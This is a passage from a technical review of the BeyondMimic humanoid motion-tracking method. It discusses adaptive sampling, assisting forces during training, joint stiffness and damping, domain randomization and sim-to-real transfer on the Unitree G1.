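|---|---|---|
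| Cristiano Ronaldo's celebration | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Swallow Balance | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| dance1_subject1 | failed at the cartwheel | 8,000 |
| dance2_subject1 | failed at a spinning jump | 9,000 |
| fightAndSports1_subject1 | failed at a balance | 10,000 |

Training with uniform starts still failed on the three long recordings after 30,000 iterations, at least three times as many as training with the sampler needed. Both methods worked on the short clips, which makes sense because a clip of a few seconds has no long easy stretches to take up training time.

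The paper mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, trained one policy for all 40 LAFAN1 recordings by a faster method and ran every setting with three seeds. In one setting, the runs reached the target after 3,000, 1,800 and 2,300 iterations. Chen's method differs a good deal from BeyondMimic's, so this is only a rough guide, but luck alone could perhaps explain a gap like the one between 2,800 and 1,800 on the short clips. It is much less likely to explain three failures out of three on the long recordings.

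The comparison covers only 3 of the 25 long recordings and tests the complete sampler against uniform starts. It therefore does not show how much the backward window contributes, or how sensitive the result is to the decay and the uniform share. The August text gives no values for either of these two settings. *X-WBC* (2026), a controller for several humanoid robots, also uses one-second bins, with a window of four seconds before a failure and a uniform share of 0.1.

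Completing a motion is also a poor measure of how accurately the robot performs it. Fu and colleagues measured accuracy in simulation and found that adaptive sampling can reduce it. They trained BeyondMimic with and without the sampler on a 37-second breakdance and on a Webster flip, an aerial clip of about eight seconds. On the breakdance, the sampler raised the error in body position by 40% and lowered the share of frames completed before the first failure by 0.8 percentage points. On the flip, the error rose by 9% and the share of completed frames hardly changed. Without the sampler, the policies for both motions already completed more than 98% of the frames. Fu and colleagues suggest that in these cases the sampler concentrated training too heavily on the hard parts, which made average tracking worse.

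These results are compatible with those of Liao and colleagues. Extra practice seems to help most when one obstacle prevents the robot from finishing, and may do harm once the robot can finish and only needs to become more precise.

### When failure rates point to the wrong place

The sampler relies on practice eventually lowering a high failure rate, which doesn't work if the reference motion includes something the robot cannot do. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a G1 on martial arts motions reconstructed from video, which can contain mid-air poses that are physically impossible for the robot. An attempt that starts in one of these poses fails whatever the policy does, so the pose's failure rate stays high and the sampler keeps returning to it.

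Lei and colleagues propose choosing the starting moments from the reference alone. For each frame $t$, they add up the squared joint speeds and the squared linear and angular speeds of the bodies. The sum $E_t$ serves as a rough measure of kinetic energy, and the probability of starting at the frame is

$$p_t \propto \exp\big(-\max(E_t, E_0)\big)$$

where $E_0$ is the value for the first frame. Slow moments before take-off and after landing get most of the starts. In the middle of a jump, 14 bodies moving at 2 m/s would contribute 56 to the sum, which makes a start there practically impossible. The lower limit $E_0$ keeps the sampler from concentrating on frames that are almost motionless. The drawback is that these probabilities never respond to the robot's progress: a slow moment the robot has already mastered gets as many starts as an equally slow one where it keeps falling.

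Motion capture produces fewer impossible poses than video but doesn't rule them out, since Unitree's retargeting of LAFAN1 ignores dynamics. Other trackers still use failure rates but limit their influence. *X-WBC* caps a bin's failure rate at 50 times the average and drops bins where the robot fails at least 98% of the time. *M3imic* (2026), another whole-body controller, caps the probability of any one-second segment and starts training with a larger share of uniform sampling, which it gradually lowers.

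Chen describes the opposite error, where the sampler gives too little practice to a second that needs it. The finished policy runs without the random variation in commands and physics used in training. Some seconds may be unlearnable with all this variation, so training keeps starting there. At others, the policy fails only when the finished version performs the whole recording, sometimes after minutes of tracking. In Chen's mix of 40 recordings, the moments before the hardest spot received only about 1% of the practice, although the policy learned that recording quickly when trained on it alone.

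Chen therefore tests the policy during training under the conditions of the final performance. Every 125 iterations, a separate simulation goes through all the recordings, starting each test four to nine seconds before the stretch it checks. It spreads each failure over the second in which it occurs and the ten seconds before it, and the resulting map is used to choose 15% of training starts. The benefit is still uncertain. Training reached the target slightly sooner without the map, after an average of 1,900 iterations instead of about 2,070. But in later tests, policies trained without the map failed 18 times and those trained with it failed 9 times, out of more than 7,000 runs each.

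### What extra starts cannot supply

Fu and colleagues at Zhejiang University examined a problem that remains even when the sampler picks the right second. BeyondMimic's attempts start close to the recorded pose and speed, but the robot may need to enter a difficult jump or turn in a somewhat different state, with its weight shifted or its speed changed to suit its own body. If the policy never reaches such a state, more starts at the same second may not help.

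Their method gives the simulated robot temporary help. A force and a torque act on its base, the main body that no motor controls directly. The force works like a spring with damping:

$$f = \rho K\,(p^{*} + \delta - p) - K_d\, v$$

Here $p$ and $v$ are the position and velocity of the base, $p^{*}$ is its recorded position, and $\delta$ is a small offset chosen by a second neural network. The scale $\rho$ sets the strength of the assisting force. At full strength and with no offset, a motionless base that is 10 cm too low gets an upward push of about 100 newtons. A reward term discourages the second network from using more force than necessary.

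After 5,000 iterations with full help, training continues for 35,000 more while $\rho$ falls from 1 to almost 0. It drops by 0.00005 at a time, and only when the robot fails less than 5% of the time in every segment of the motion. Each segment also has its own limits on tracking error, which loosen when the robot fails there often and tighten again as it improves. Half of the sampling weight depends on failures and half on how much help the robot needs. (ZEST, another 2026 tracker, also combines temporary forces with a failure-driven sampler.)

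Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five motions and compared it with a BeyondMimic policy that was trained for the same number of iterations and already used adaptive sampling. For the evaluation, they switched off all help and ran each policy 256 times in simulation.

| Motion | Frames before first failure, BeyondMimic | Frames before first failure, with temporary help | Change in body position error |
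|---|---|---|---|
| Jump twist (8 s) | 57.84% | 99.61% | −37.8% |
| Webster flip (8 s) | 99.63% | 99.65% | −15.7% |
| Helicopter (8 s) | 99.40% | 98.91% | −8.6% |
| Breakdance (37 s) | 98.07% | 98.58% | −19.7% |
| Dance (131 s) | 99.81% | 99.49% | −4.5% |

The jump twist was the only motion that BeyondMimic often failed to finish. The help brought almost no benefit on the dance, which is long but relatively simple, and joint-angle error rose by 9%.

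The breakdance shows that counting failures can miss movements the robot doesn't copy. At one point the performer turns around, but the BeyondMimic policy turned the robot by only a small angle and then stopped. At another, the performer crosses one leg over the other, but the robot kept both feet near the floor. A robot can avoid a difficult movement this way and still stay within the limits on height and tilt, so the attempt continues, the failure rate stays low, and the sampler doesn't add practice there.

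To find out whether the approach to a difficult moment matters, Fu and colleagues picked seven moments of the breakdance at which BeyondMimic had much larger errors than their own policy, which was trained with help. They started both policies 0.25, 0.5 and 1 second before each moment, from states that BeyondMimic had reached, states that their own policy had reached, and states in the recording. An attempt succeeded if the robot came close to the reference pose at about the right time.

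Both policies succeeded more often from the states reached by the policy trained with help than from those reached by BeyondMimic. One second ahead, both also did better from the states reached by the policy trained with help than from the recorded states. A sampler that starts attempts only close to the recording can't directly supply the states that policy reached.

In the same test on the Webster flip, starting from the better states raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points at a quarter of a second but only 7.5 at a full second. The advantage of the policy trained with help grew from 1.2 to 22.5 points between those times, presumably because it had more time to correct a poor start. The test is somewhat biased towards that policy, since the chosen moments were ones where BeyondMimic did badly. It is also a test of finished policies and not of which states they visited during training.

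The sampler is still useful in the new method. It had made BeyondMimic less accurate on the breakdance, but on the same motion it reduced the body position error of the policy trained with help by 13% and raised the share of completed frames from 96.78% to 98.58%. More practice on a hard second seems to help once the robot has found a workable way through it.

The helping force alone did not produce these gains. Fu and colleagues also trained a version that kept the force but used BeyondMimic's own sampler and left out the adjustable error limits and the measures that keep the networks able to learn as the help fades. After 40,000 iterations, this version still had 91% of the help on the jump twist and 46% on the breakdance. It learned to do without help on the other three motions, but its body position errors were 32% to 52% higher than plain BeyondMimic's.

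## Sprints, spins and kicks: setting the stiffness of the joints

Extra practice can teach the robot to finish a jump in simulation. On the real robot, the landing also depends on how stiffly the motors hold the joints. BeyondMimic sets this stiffness before training starts.

The August motions include out-and-back sprints, hops on one and two legs, two cartwheels in a row, and forward jumps with turns of 180 and 360 degrees. Liao and colleagues note that these are passages from the three-minute references, not isolated clips. The August text gives no joint speeds or torques, so the figures below are rough estimates from simple mechanics for a robot of about 35 kg. They also cover the aerial cartwheel and the kicks from November.

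### What the fast motions demand

If the robot's centre of mass rises 20 cm after take-off in a 360-degree jump, the robot spends 0.4 seconds in the air. Even if it makes a quarter of the turn while its feet are on the floor, it has to turn the other 270 degrees in the air, at nearly two turns per second. Once airborne, it can turn faster by pulling its arms in or slower by spreading them, but it cannot change its angular momentum, so the push-off must supply all of it. The same is true of an aerial cartwheel, where the robot cannot push again with its hands halfway round.

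The robot lands at about 2 m/s. If its legs bend enough to stop the body over 10 cm, the floor pushes up with an average force of three times the robot's weight, or about 1,000 newtons. If they stop it over 2 cm, the average force is eleven times its weight. With half the force on each leg, acting 12 cm from the knee, each knee needs about 62 N·m of torque for the 10 cm stop and 227 N·m for the 2 cm stop, but the G1's knee can deliver at most 139 N·m.

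In a sprint, much of the effort goes into swinging the legs. A straight leg of 6 kg, with its centre of mass 30 cm below the hip, has a rotational inertia of at least 0.54 kg·m². Swinging it 0.6 rad (34 degrees) forward and back once a second takes a peak torque of 13 N·m. The torque grows with the square of the frequency, so at two swings a second the peak is 51 N·m, more than half of the hip's maximum of 88 N·m. Folding the knee during the swing, as human sprinters do, reduces the inertia.

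A kick depends more on the motors' speed than on their strength. If the knee straightens by 1.5 rad in 0.15 seconds, its speed peaks at almost 16 rad/s, and its limit is 20 rad/s. Friction makes such movements harder still. According to MuJoCo's notes on modelling motors, friction and drag subtract from a motor's torque when it drives a movement but add to it when it brakes one. The same motor can therefore resist a landing with slightly more torque than it can put into a take-off.

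Cartwheels put the robot's weight on its arms, which are much weaker than its legs. The elbow delivers at most 25 N·m, so if one hand briefly carries the whole weight, the line of force must pass within about 7 cm of the elbow. The arm therefore has to stay nearly straight. *ZEST* (2026) tested a cartwheel on both Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the G1. It also stresses accurate hand placement and control of the fast rotation. The G1's reference motion for the cartwheel was about two seconds longer than Atlas's.

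### Why stiff joints suit animation

The motor controller turns each joint setpoint $q^*$ into a torque with a simple formula:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's measured angle and $\dot q$ its speed. The stiffness $k_p$ sets how strongly the joint pulls towards the setpoint, like a spring, and the damping $k_d$ sets how strongly it resists movement. Engineers call this formula a proportional-derivative (PD) controller and the two constants its gains. The policy sends a new setpoint every 20 milliseconds, and between setpoints only the PD controller reacts to what happens to the leg.

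Animation researchers often set joint stiffness very high. A simulated character's limbs then go almost exactly where the policy sends them, at least when they touch nothing, so the policy mostly has to choose the right angles. Liao and colleagues give three reasons why this works poorly on a real robot.

The first is impact. Suppose a landing bends the knee at 5 rad/s, so that it bends another 0.1 rad before the next setpoint. With BeyondMimic's knee gains, about 99 N·m/rad and 6.3 N·m·s/rad, the joint is then resisting with 41 N·m, and it yields. With ten times the stiffness, and damping raised to match, the formula gives about 200 N·m. The motor reaches its limit, and more of the shock goes into the gears and the rest of the body.

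Stiffness also multiplies errors in the measured joint angle. An error of 0.002 rad at the knee changes the torque by 0.2 N·m at BeyondMimic's stiffness and by 2 N·m at ten times that value. Damping multiplies errors in the measured joint speed, which adds further torque error.

The third reason is that a soft joint makes the motor's load easier for the policy to infer from its previous action, which gives the setpoint, and the joint angle. The larger the load, the farther the joint sits from its setpoint. A knee that delivers 50 N·m while holding still is off by 0.5 rad. On a joint ten times as stiff, the gap is only 0.05 rad and harder to distinguish from noise.

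### Gains from the motor's inertia

DeepMimic's policy also sends joint angles to PD controllers, and Mirza and Singh name the tuning of these controllers as one of the method's main limitations. Liao and colleagues replace most of that tuning with a rule adapted from earlier work by Raibert and colleagues. It starts from reflected inertia, the resistance to acceleration that the motor's spinning rotor adds at the joint:

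$$I = N^2\, I_{\text{motor}}$$

The gear ratio $N$ appears twice because the gears change both speed and torque. The rotor turns $N$ times as fast as the joint, so it must accelerate $N$ times as much. The gears also multiply the motor's torque by $N$, so each unit of torque spent accelerating the rotor reduces the torque at the joint by $N$ units. With a gear ratio of 20, a rotor resists the joint's acceleration 400 times as much as it would without gears.

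The gains follow from treating the joint as a mass on a spring:

$$k_p = I\,\omega^2, \qquad k_d = 2\,I\,\zeta\,\omega$$

The natural frequency $\omega$ is how fast the joint would swing around its setpoint without damping. Liao and colleagues choose 10 Hz, or 62.8 rad/s, which they consider relatively low. At a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 1, the joint returns to its setpoint as quickly as it can without overshooting. They use 2, which makes the joint overdamped.

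For a joint with a reflected inertia of 0.01 kg·m² and a maximum torque of 88 N·m, the rule gives

$$k_p = 0.01 \times 62.8^2 \approx 39.5 \text{ N·m/rad}, \qquad k_d = 2 \times 0.01 \times 2 \times 62.8 \approx 2.5 \text{ N·m·s/rad}$$

These numbers are close to those of the G1's hip. The robot has motors of several sizes, and the same rule covers them all:

| Joint | Reflected inertia (kg·m²) | Stiffness (N·m/rad) | Damping (N·m·s/rad) | Maximum torque (N·m) |
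|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip, forward and back | 0.0102 | 40.2 | 2.56 | 88 |
| Knee | 0.0251 | 99.1 | 6.31 | 139 |
| Ankle | 0.0072 | 28.5 | 1.81 | 50 |
| Shoulder and elbow | 0.0036 | 14.3 | 0.91 | 25 |

For a walking policy on Unitree's larger H1, NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13* lists a leg stiffness of 150 to 200 and a damping of 5. The G1's ratio of damping to stiffness is 2 to 2.5 times the H1's.

Liao and colleagues overdamp because their inertia is too low. It includes the rotor but leaves out the limb that the joint has to move. If the true inertia is $J$, the gains actually produce

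$$\omega_{\text{true}} = \omega\sqrt{I/J}, \qquad \zeta_{\text{true}} = \zeta\sqrt{I/J}$$

A nominal damping ratio of 2 therefore falls to 1 when the limb brings the total inertia to four times the motor's own. A straight leg adds much more inertia than that. Adding its 0.54 kg·m² to the 0.01 in the example lowers the hip's natural frequency to about 1.4 Hz and its damping ratio to 0.27. If the policy held the setpoint still, the leg would swing past it several times before settling. The policy has to provide the rest of the damping by moving the setpoint.

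*Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* criticizes rules of this kind, which use reflected inertia alone with a high natural frequency.

The 2026 paper adds the limb's inertia to the motor's and sets the joints of the Themis humanoid to a frequency of only 1–2 Hz. Themis has motors with high inertia and low gear ratios, which respond less like stiff servos than the G1's do, and high gains can make the drive flex in ways the simulator doesn't model. At the hip, the two rules differ less than you would expect from their frequencies. For the straight leg above, a true frequency of 1–2 Hz means a stiffness between 22 and 87 N·m/rad, and BeyondMimic's 39.5 is within that range. The rules differ greatly at the ankle because a foot adds little inertia, perhaps 0.002 kg·m², so a rule based on 2 Hz would give the G1's ankle less than 2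 N·m/rad instead of 28.5.

### Setpoints that the joint never reaches

The policy's raw outputs are plain numbers, mostly of moderate size. For each joint, BeyondMimic converts the output $a$ into a setpoint around a fixed nominal angle $\bar q$:

$$q^* = \bar q + \alpha\, a, \qquad \alpha = 0.25\,\frac{\tau_{\max}}{k_p}$$

The action scale $\alpha$ for the joint in the example is $0.25 \times 88 / 39.5$, or about 0.56 rad. An action of 1 places the setpoint 0.56 rad from the nominal angle. If the joint is at rest at the nominal angle, the resulting torque is $39.5 \times 0.56$, or 22 N·m, a quarter of the maximum.

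The stiffness cancels out, so an action of 1 commands a quarter of the available torque at both the knee and the elbow. Early in training, when its actions are mostly random, the policy therefore tries torques in proportion to each joint's strength. The smoothness penalty applies to changes in the action, so it also treats strong and weak joints alike. According to Liao and colleagues, the scale is based on the assumptions that contacts mostly happen near the nominal pose and that the robot's designers gave stronger motors to the joints that carry more load.

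In the same example, producing full torque from the nominal pose requires an action of 4, which places the setpoint 2.2 rad away. That may be well outside the joint's range, which BeyondMimic deliberately allows. At low stiffness, the setpoint is used to request torque, and the joint seldom reaches it.

If the software clipped setpoints to each joint's range, the knee could not push off with its full torque. The G1's knee can extend only 0.087 rad past straight. When it is bent by 0.3 rad, straightening it with the full 139 N·m requires a setpoint of −1.1 rad, which is 63 degrees past straight. With clipping, the knee could push with only 38 N·m, and with less as the leg straightened. The ankle would lose a larger share of its torque. Its sideways range is 0.26 rad in each direction, so from the middle it could produce only 7.5 of its 50 N·m, although a robot on one foot relies on that torque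 to keep its balance. The penalty on joint limits applies to the measured angle, so a setpoint far outside the range incurs no penalty by itself.

Fast movements need setpoints further from the joint's current angle because the damping resists all speed, including the speed the motion calls for. To keep an unloaded joint moving at a steady speed, the setpoint has to stay ahead of it by $k_d/k_p$ times that speed. This ratio is $2\zeta/\omega$, or 0.064 seconds, for every joint. At 10 rad/s in a kick, the setpoint is 0.64 rad ahead. If a policy sent the recorded angles as setpoints, the joints would always lag behind the recorded motion, and the knees would sag under the robot's weight.

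### The same gains for a walk and a spin kick

A spin kick uses the same gains as a slow walk, because nothing in the rule depends on the motion. The rule uses the motors' inertia and the same frequency and damping ratio for every joint. The policy learns a different sequence of setpoints for each recording.

The policy can also make a soft joint behave like a stiffer one. If a joint is 0.1 rad past where it should be and the policy moves the setpoint 0.3 rad back, the spring pulls four times as hard as it would with a fixed setpoint, as if it were four times as stiff. The correction arrives only with the next command, which is too late for the first instants of an impact but soon enough for most of a kick or a balance.

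The policy learns its setpoints for particular gains, so the robot has to use the same gains. With twice the stiffness, the same setpoint would produce roughly twice the torque in a joint at rest. HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Inference*, the software that runs the policies on the robot, reads the gains and the order of the joints from the file that contains the network. NVIDIA likewise tells users of its H1 tutorial to match the policy's joint settings, which may differ from those in the robot's model file.

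Low gains do not guarantee that the whole robot will yield when pushed. *SoftMimic* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often produces stiff policies. A tracking reward favors forcing a pushed arm back into place, and yielding properly takes coordinated movements of the whole body. SoftMimic instead trains the robot to depart from the reference by an amount that depends on the force and on a stiffness the user chooses. BeyondMimic's reward includes nothing like this, so its soft joints mainly help in the short time before the policy responds.

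*ImpedanceMimic* (2026) has the policy set the stiffness and damping itself. It also compares policies with fixed gains, and in one set of tests, doubling the normal gains changed most of the reported measures by less than 15%. Policies can apparently adapt to a fairly wide range of gains if they train with them from the start, which makes it more plausible that one approximate rule is good enough for every motion.

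## Standing on one leg: transfer to the robot without tuning for each motion

In the Swallow Balance, the G1 stands on one leg and tips forward until its torso and raised leg are roughly horizontal. The movement is slow and takes much less torque than a spin kick, but it leaves little room for error. The robot's foot reaches only about 3 cm to either side of its centre line, and the centre of mass has to stay above it. Once the centre of mass has begun to drift sideways, and if the robot does nothing, the drift grows 2.7-fold every

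$$\sqrt{h/g} = \sqrt{0.65/9.81} \approx 0.26 \text{ seconds}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the centre of mass, roughly 0.65 m, and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. Starting from rest, an error of 5 mm grows to 3 cm in about 0.6 seconds. The policy can correct such errors, but it learned to do so in a simulator whose masses, motors and floor differ a little from the real ones.

Liao and colleagues took this clip from HuB, a balancing project from the first half of 2025, and a clip of Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration from another project, ASAP. Both projects had put special work into transferring their motions to the robot.

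### What HuB and ASAP did

*HuB* (2025) trains the G1 on six balance tasks, with reference motions taken from video. Much of the work goes into preparing these references. A program holds the supporting foot still, discards motions in which the centre of mass strays more than 20 cm from the middle of that foot, and lengthens the two-footed stance before and after the balance. The reward has extra terms for keeping the centre of mass over the supporting foot, the raised foot off the ground, and the feet apart. It also tolerates larger position errors than BeyondMimic's, with a $\sigma$ of 0.6 m instead of 0.3 m, so that the robot can shift its weight to suit its own body rather than a person's.

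To prepare the policy for the real robot, HuB trained it on orientation readings with errors that drift over time, as a real sensor's do. HuB also pushed the simulated robot every second, changing its speed by up to 0.5 m/s. In simulated tests of the Swallow Balance, the full method succeeded every time. Success fell to 92% without the sensor errors in training and to 90% without the pushes.

On the real robot, HuB completed the Swallow Balance in four of five attempts and four other tasks in all five. With OmniH2O, an earlier tracker that the HuB team retrained on the same motions, the robot managed only the deep squat and never lifted its leg in the single-leg stand.

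The celebration includes a jump with a half turn in the air. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, dealt with the simulator's errors by learning a correction from the real robot. They first trained policies in simulation, ran them on a G1 and recorded its movements with motion-capture cameras. When they replayed the same commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently. A second network, $\pi^\Delta$, then learned to adjust the commands until the simulated robot moved as the real one had:

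$$f^{\text{ASAP}}(s,a) = f^{\text{sim}}\big(s,\; a + \pi^\Delta(s,a)\big)$$

The function $f^{\text{sim}}$ is one step of the original simulator from state $s$ with command $a$. For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. Gao and colleagues continued training each policy in the corrected simulator, then ran it on the robot without the correction, since the real motors are already weaker.

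Correcting all 23 joints in use would have required more than 400 recorded clips, but the jumps and kicks overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. The team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, which move through a mechanical linkage that is hard to simulate. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm on a kick that was among the recorded motions, and from 159 to 112 mm on LeBron James's "Silencer" celebration, which was not among them.

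In ASAP's experiments on the real robot, apparently a single correction, learned from five motions, also improved a sixth motion. This doesn't match Liao and colleagues' description of ASAP's corrections as specific to each motion and likely to overfit to it. ASAP did still run the final round of policy training separately for each motion.

Liao and colleagues also criticize HuB and KungfuBot, another tracker from 2025, whose side kick they borrowed. They say both transferred well, but only for single short motions and with carefully hand-crafted randomization. HuB uses the same pushes, sensor errors and tolerance to test the Swallow Balance and a high kick, so these settings seem tuned for balancing in general more than for each clip. The HuB team acknowledges that parts of the method may not suit jumping or parkour.

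### Three physical properties and a push

BeyondMimic varies three physical properties during training and also pushes the simulated robot at random. The August text gives no ranges for any of this. *PHUMA* lists the following for its version, which also varies the motor gains:

| Property | Range in *PHUMA* | Real error it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction (static) | 0.3 to 1.6 | A floor or sole that grips more or less than the simulated one |
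| Zero position of each joint | ±0.025 rad (1.4°) | Imperfect calibration of the joint sensors |
| Torso's centre of mass | ±2.5 cm front to back, ±5 cm sideways and vertically | A battery, computer or cables that weigh or sit differently than in the model |

An error in a joint's zero position affects both the policy's measurements and its commands. If the ankle sensor reads 0.025 rad too high, the policy receives the wrong angle and the motor's target is 0.025 rad too low. On one leg, this tilts the whole body and moves a centre of mass at a height of 0.65 m by 1.6 cm. If the torso makes up a quarter of the robot's mass, a 5 cm error in the torso's centre of mass moves the whole robot's centre of mass by about another 1.2 cm. In the worst case, the two errors add up to nearly all of the 3 cm available.

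Training with these offsets favours policies that respond to the body's measured tilt and movement, because a policy that always sent the same ankle setpoint for the same pose would fall. Friction matters more in the celebration, where the robot has to push off into a turn and land without its feet sliding.

The pushes stand in for whatever the simulator lacks, such as parts that flex, rather than for one particular error. They do this by putting the robot into states it would otherwise rarely reach. The *SuperMimic* paper describes BeyondMimic's pushes as sudden changes in the velocity of the robot's base. For a later tracker, *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists a push every one to three seconds, with changes in forward or backward speed of up to 0.5 m/s.

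On one leg, a push of that size is severe. To stop a sideways movement at speed $v$ without stepping, the foot has to press on the floor at a distance of

$$x = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

beyond the point below the centre of mass. At 0.1 m/s, this distance is 2.6 cm, just within the foot. At 0.5 m/s, it is 13 cm, so the robot has to step, hop or swing its arms and raised leg. The HuB team tried replacing its pushes with larger, rarer ones of up to 1 m/s every five seconds. Simulated success on the Swallow Balance dropped from 100% to 97%, and the supporting foot slid more, at 99 instead of 81 mm/s.

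The August text doesn't describe measuring the team's own robot to calibrate the simulator. It mentions "accurate modeling" but doesn't give the source of the masses and motor data, which was probably Unitree's own model of the G1.

### Why more variation can make a robot cautious

Training with randomization looks for the policy with the best average result over all the simulated variants:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

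Here $\xi$ is one set of physical properties, $p$ is the distribution the simulator draws it from, and $J$ is the policy's expected total reward with those properties. BeyondMimic's policy has no direct measurement of how slippery the floor is, so it has to learn movements that work on most floors.

Suppose a fast turn tracks the celebration perfectly but makes the robot fall immediately on the most slippery 20% of the simulated floors, while a slower turn works on every floor but gets only 95% of the maximum reward. The fast turn averages 80%, so training produces the slower turn, and the robot uses it even on the good floor in the laboratory. If only 2% of the simulated floors were that slippery, the fast turn would average 98% and be the better choice.

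*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise notes, in general terms, that training across widely different dynamics can make a policy conservative even on the normal robot. Randomizing too broadly can also slow training and worsen the final result, according to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026).

Jerky movement probably has a different cause. A policy trained throughout with hard pushes and noisy sensor readings may learn to correct every small deviation sharply. On the real robot, some of those deviations are only sensor errors, and correcting them sharply shakes the body.

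The evidence for this from *HuB* is mixed. In the simulated Swallow Balance, the commands changed by 0.83 rad per frame with the larger pushes, compared with 0.51 for the full method. Training without pushes also made the commands less smooth, at 0.74. On the high kick, the larger pushes did no harm, while training without pushes raised the change per frame from 0.46 to 6.40 rad. Some disturbance evidently makes a policy smoother, but the amount a policy can tolerate before it gets less smooth depends on the motion.

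Another option is to add more randomization later in training. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), which works with the Unitree H1 and Fourier N1 humanoids, first trains with limited randomization. Once the policy can imitate people, training continues with varied motor gains, joint friction, base mass and centre of mass.

### The borrowed clips on the real robot

Liao and colleagues ran the Swallow Balance and a single-leg stand on a real G1 with the same settings they used for sprints and cartwheels. The robot completed both, although it occasionally had to recover its balance. HuB's robot also made small foot adjustments when needed. Liao and colleagues don't give the number of attempts in the August text, so their results can't be ranked against HuB's four out of five.

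The recoveries may be a side effect of the shared reward. When the HuB team tightened its position tolerance to 0.3 m, the value BeyondMimic uses, the success rate for the Swallow Balance in simulation hardly changed, at 99%. But the supporting foot slid a third faster, and both feet were off the floor for an average of 3.8 frames instead of 0.9. This is only weak evidence, because the reward formulas may differ in detail.

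BeyondMimic also has no penalty for putting the raised foot down. In HuB, removing that penalty lowered simulated success on this motion from 100% to 74%. BeyondMimic's rule for ending attempts probably has the same effect as the penalty, because a foot on the floor would be far below its recorded height.

The robot performed both the Ronaldo celebration and KungfuBot's side kick five times in a row, with an operator switching the controller back on each time. Liao and colleagues saw no loss of stability or tracking quality, and point out that earlier work on these motions had shown only single performances. HuB's robot had already done its high kick ten times in a row. Five successes make luck a less likely explanation but are too few to establish a failure rate. A robot that fails one time in five would still complete five performances in a row about a third of the time.

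### Does limited randomization explain the transfer?

Liao and colleagues write that the good transfer "likely" comes from careful design: accurate modelling, targeted randomization, the choice of the policy's inputs and outputs, and fast software on the robot. The August paper does not test these four factors separately. Its two ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, concern adaptive sampling and how the diffusion model represents the robot's state. Liao and colleagues mention no separate tests of the four factors in the abstract of the November revision either.

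A test of what randomization during training contributes would train policies for the same motion with different amounts of it and run them all on the same robot. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) runs each of its BeyondMimic policies 100 times in the training simulator without randomization, 4,096 times with it, and 100 times in MuJoCo with the software that controls the real robot. These runs measure how well a finished policy copes with changed physics, but not how much randomization during training contributed.

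Later trackers that reuse much of BeyondMimic's setup offer indirect and mixed evidence. *SuperMimic* leaves out the pushes and reports that varying the physical properties was enough for transfer to the robot. The pushes may therefore be unnecessary, but SuperMimic also trains differently, and its policy receives the last ten observations. It may be able to infer from them how the robot and floor behave, which BeyondMimic's policy can hardly do from a single observation.

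*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* reports the opposite, that more randomization than BeyondMimic's made the G1 steadier on the real robot. The disagreement is limited, because both setups vary friction, the centre of mass and joint offsets, and both add pushes. The paper's setup adds only body mass and motor gains to BeyondMimic's August list. Its policies also come from a different learning algorithm, which might need more variation.

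*HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* uses the friction range that *PHUMA* lists for BeyondMimic but doubles the sideways range of the torso's centre of mass to 10 cm. It also varies mass, command delay, motor gains and sensor noise.

BeyondMimic limits its randomization mainly by varying few properties. If *PHUMA*'s values are close to the original ones, BeyondMimic varied friction over a wide range, about 0.3 to 1.6, and the policy still learned sprints and spinning jumps. The advice to "avoid excessive randomization" is therefore hard to turn into a rule for other robots.

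The trials show that the G1 can perform these clips without randomization tuned for each motion or a correction learned from the robot. It's unclear from the trials whether limiting the randomization made this possible, because the soft joints or the targets that move with the robot might matter just as much.

### Measuring the robot instead

Several other projects place more emphasis on system identification, adjusting a simulator until it matches measurements of the actual robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends doing this first and then randomizing only what remains uncertain. The robotics company Menlo follows this order. Its *Domain Randomization* uses delay ranges that match the variation Menlo measured in the robot's communication and motor software.

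The main argument for measuring is that randomization covers only the errors somebody thought to include. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* points out that the real robot may lie outside the chosen ranges. Choosing those ranges also usually takes manual tuning. *PolySim* (2025) adds that varying the parameters of one simulator doesn't change its equations, so any errors in them remain. It therefore randomizes across several simulators.

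*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* reports that even with randomized gains, friction and motor inertia, the real robot's movements deviated substantially from the simulated ones. This was partly because the robot's gears are hard to model. A network that learned corrective torques from data on the real robot worked better.

Traditional measurement methods need torque sensors, which are expensive, noisy and missing from many robots, according to *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025). These methods also tend to require controlled experiments, while newer ones try to fit the simulator to recordings of ordinary movement. *From Simulation to Reality*, a thesis on software for robot learning, includes an open toolbox for calibrating robot models.

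Measuring the wrong parameters doesn't help much either. Gao and colleagues compared their learned correction with ordinary system identification, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. Without any correction, the average position error was 81 mm after replaying one second of movement. Fitting the motor gains and the base's mass and centre of mass reduced the error only to 78 mm, while the learned correction reduced it to 38 mm. Most of the difference between the two simulators evidently came from something other than the fitted parameters.

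For a mass-produced robot like the G1, the manufacturer's model may be accurate enough that randomizing a few properties covers the remaining error. A robot with poorly documented motors, or with gears that flex and stick, would benefit more from measurement. Avoiding measurement also makes a policy less dependent on one machine. Liao and colleagues expect that other teams can reproduce their tracking results on robots of the same type, whereas a correction learned from one G1's ankles might not work on another G1.

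## Thirty clips on the real robot: sensing, computing and results

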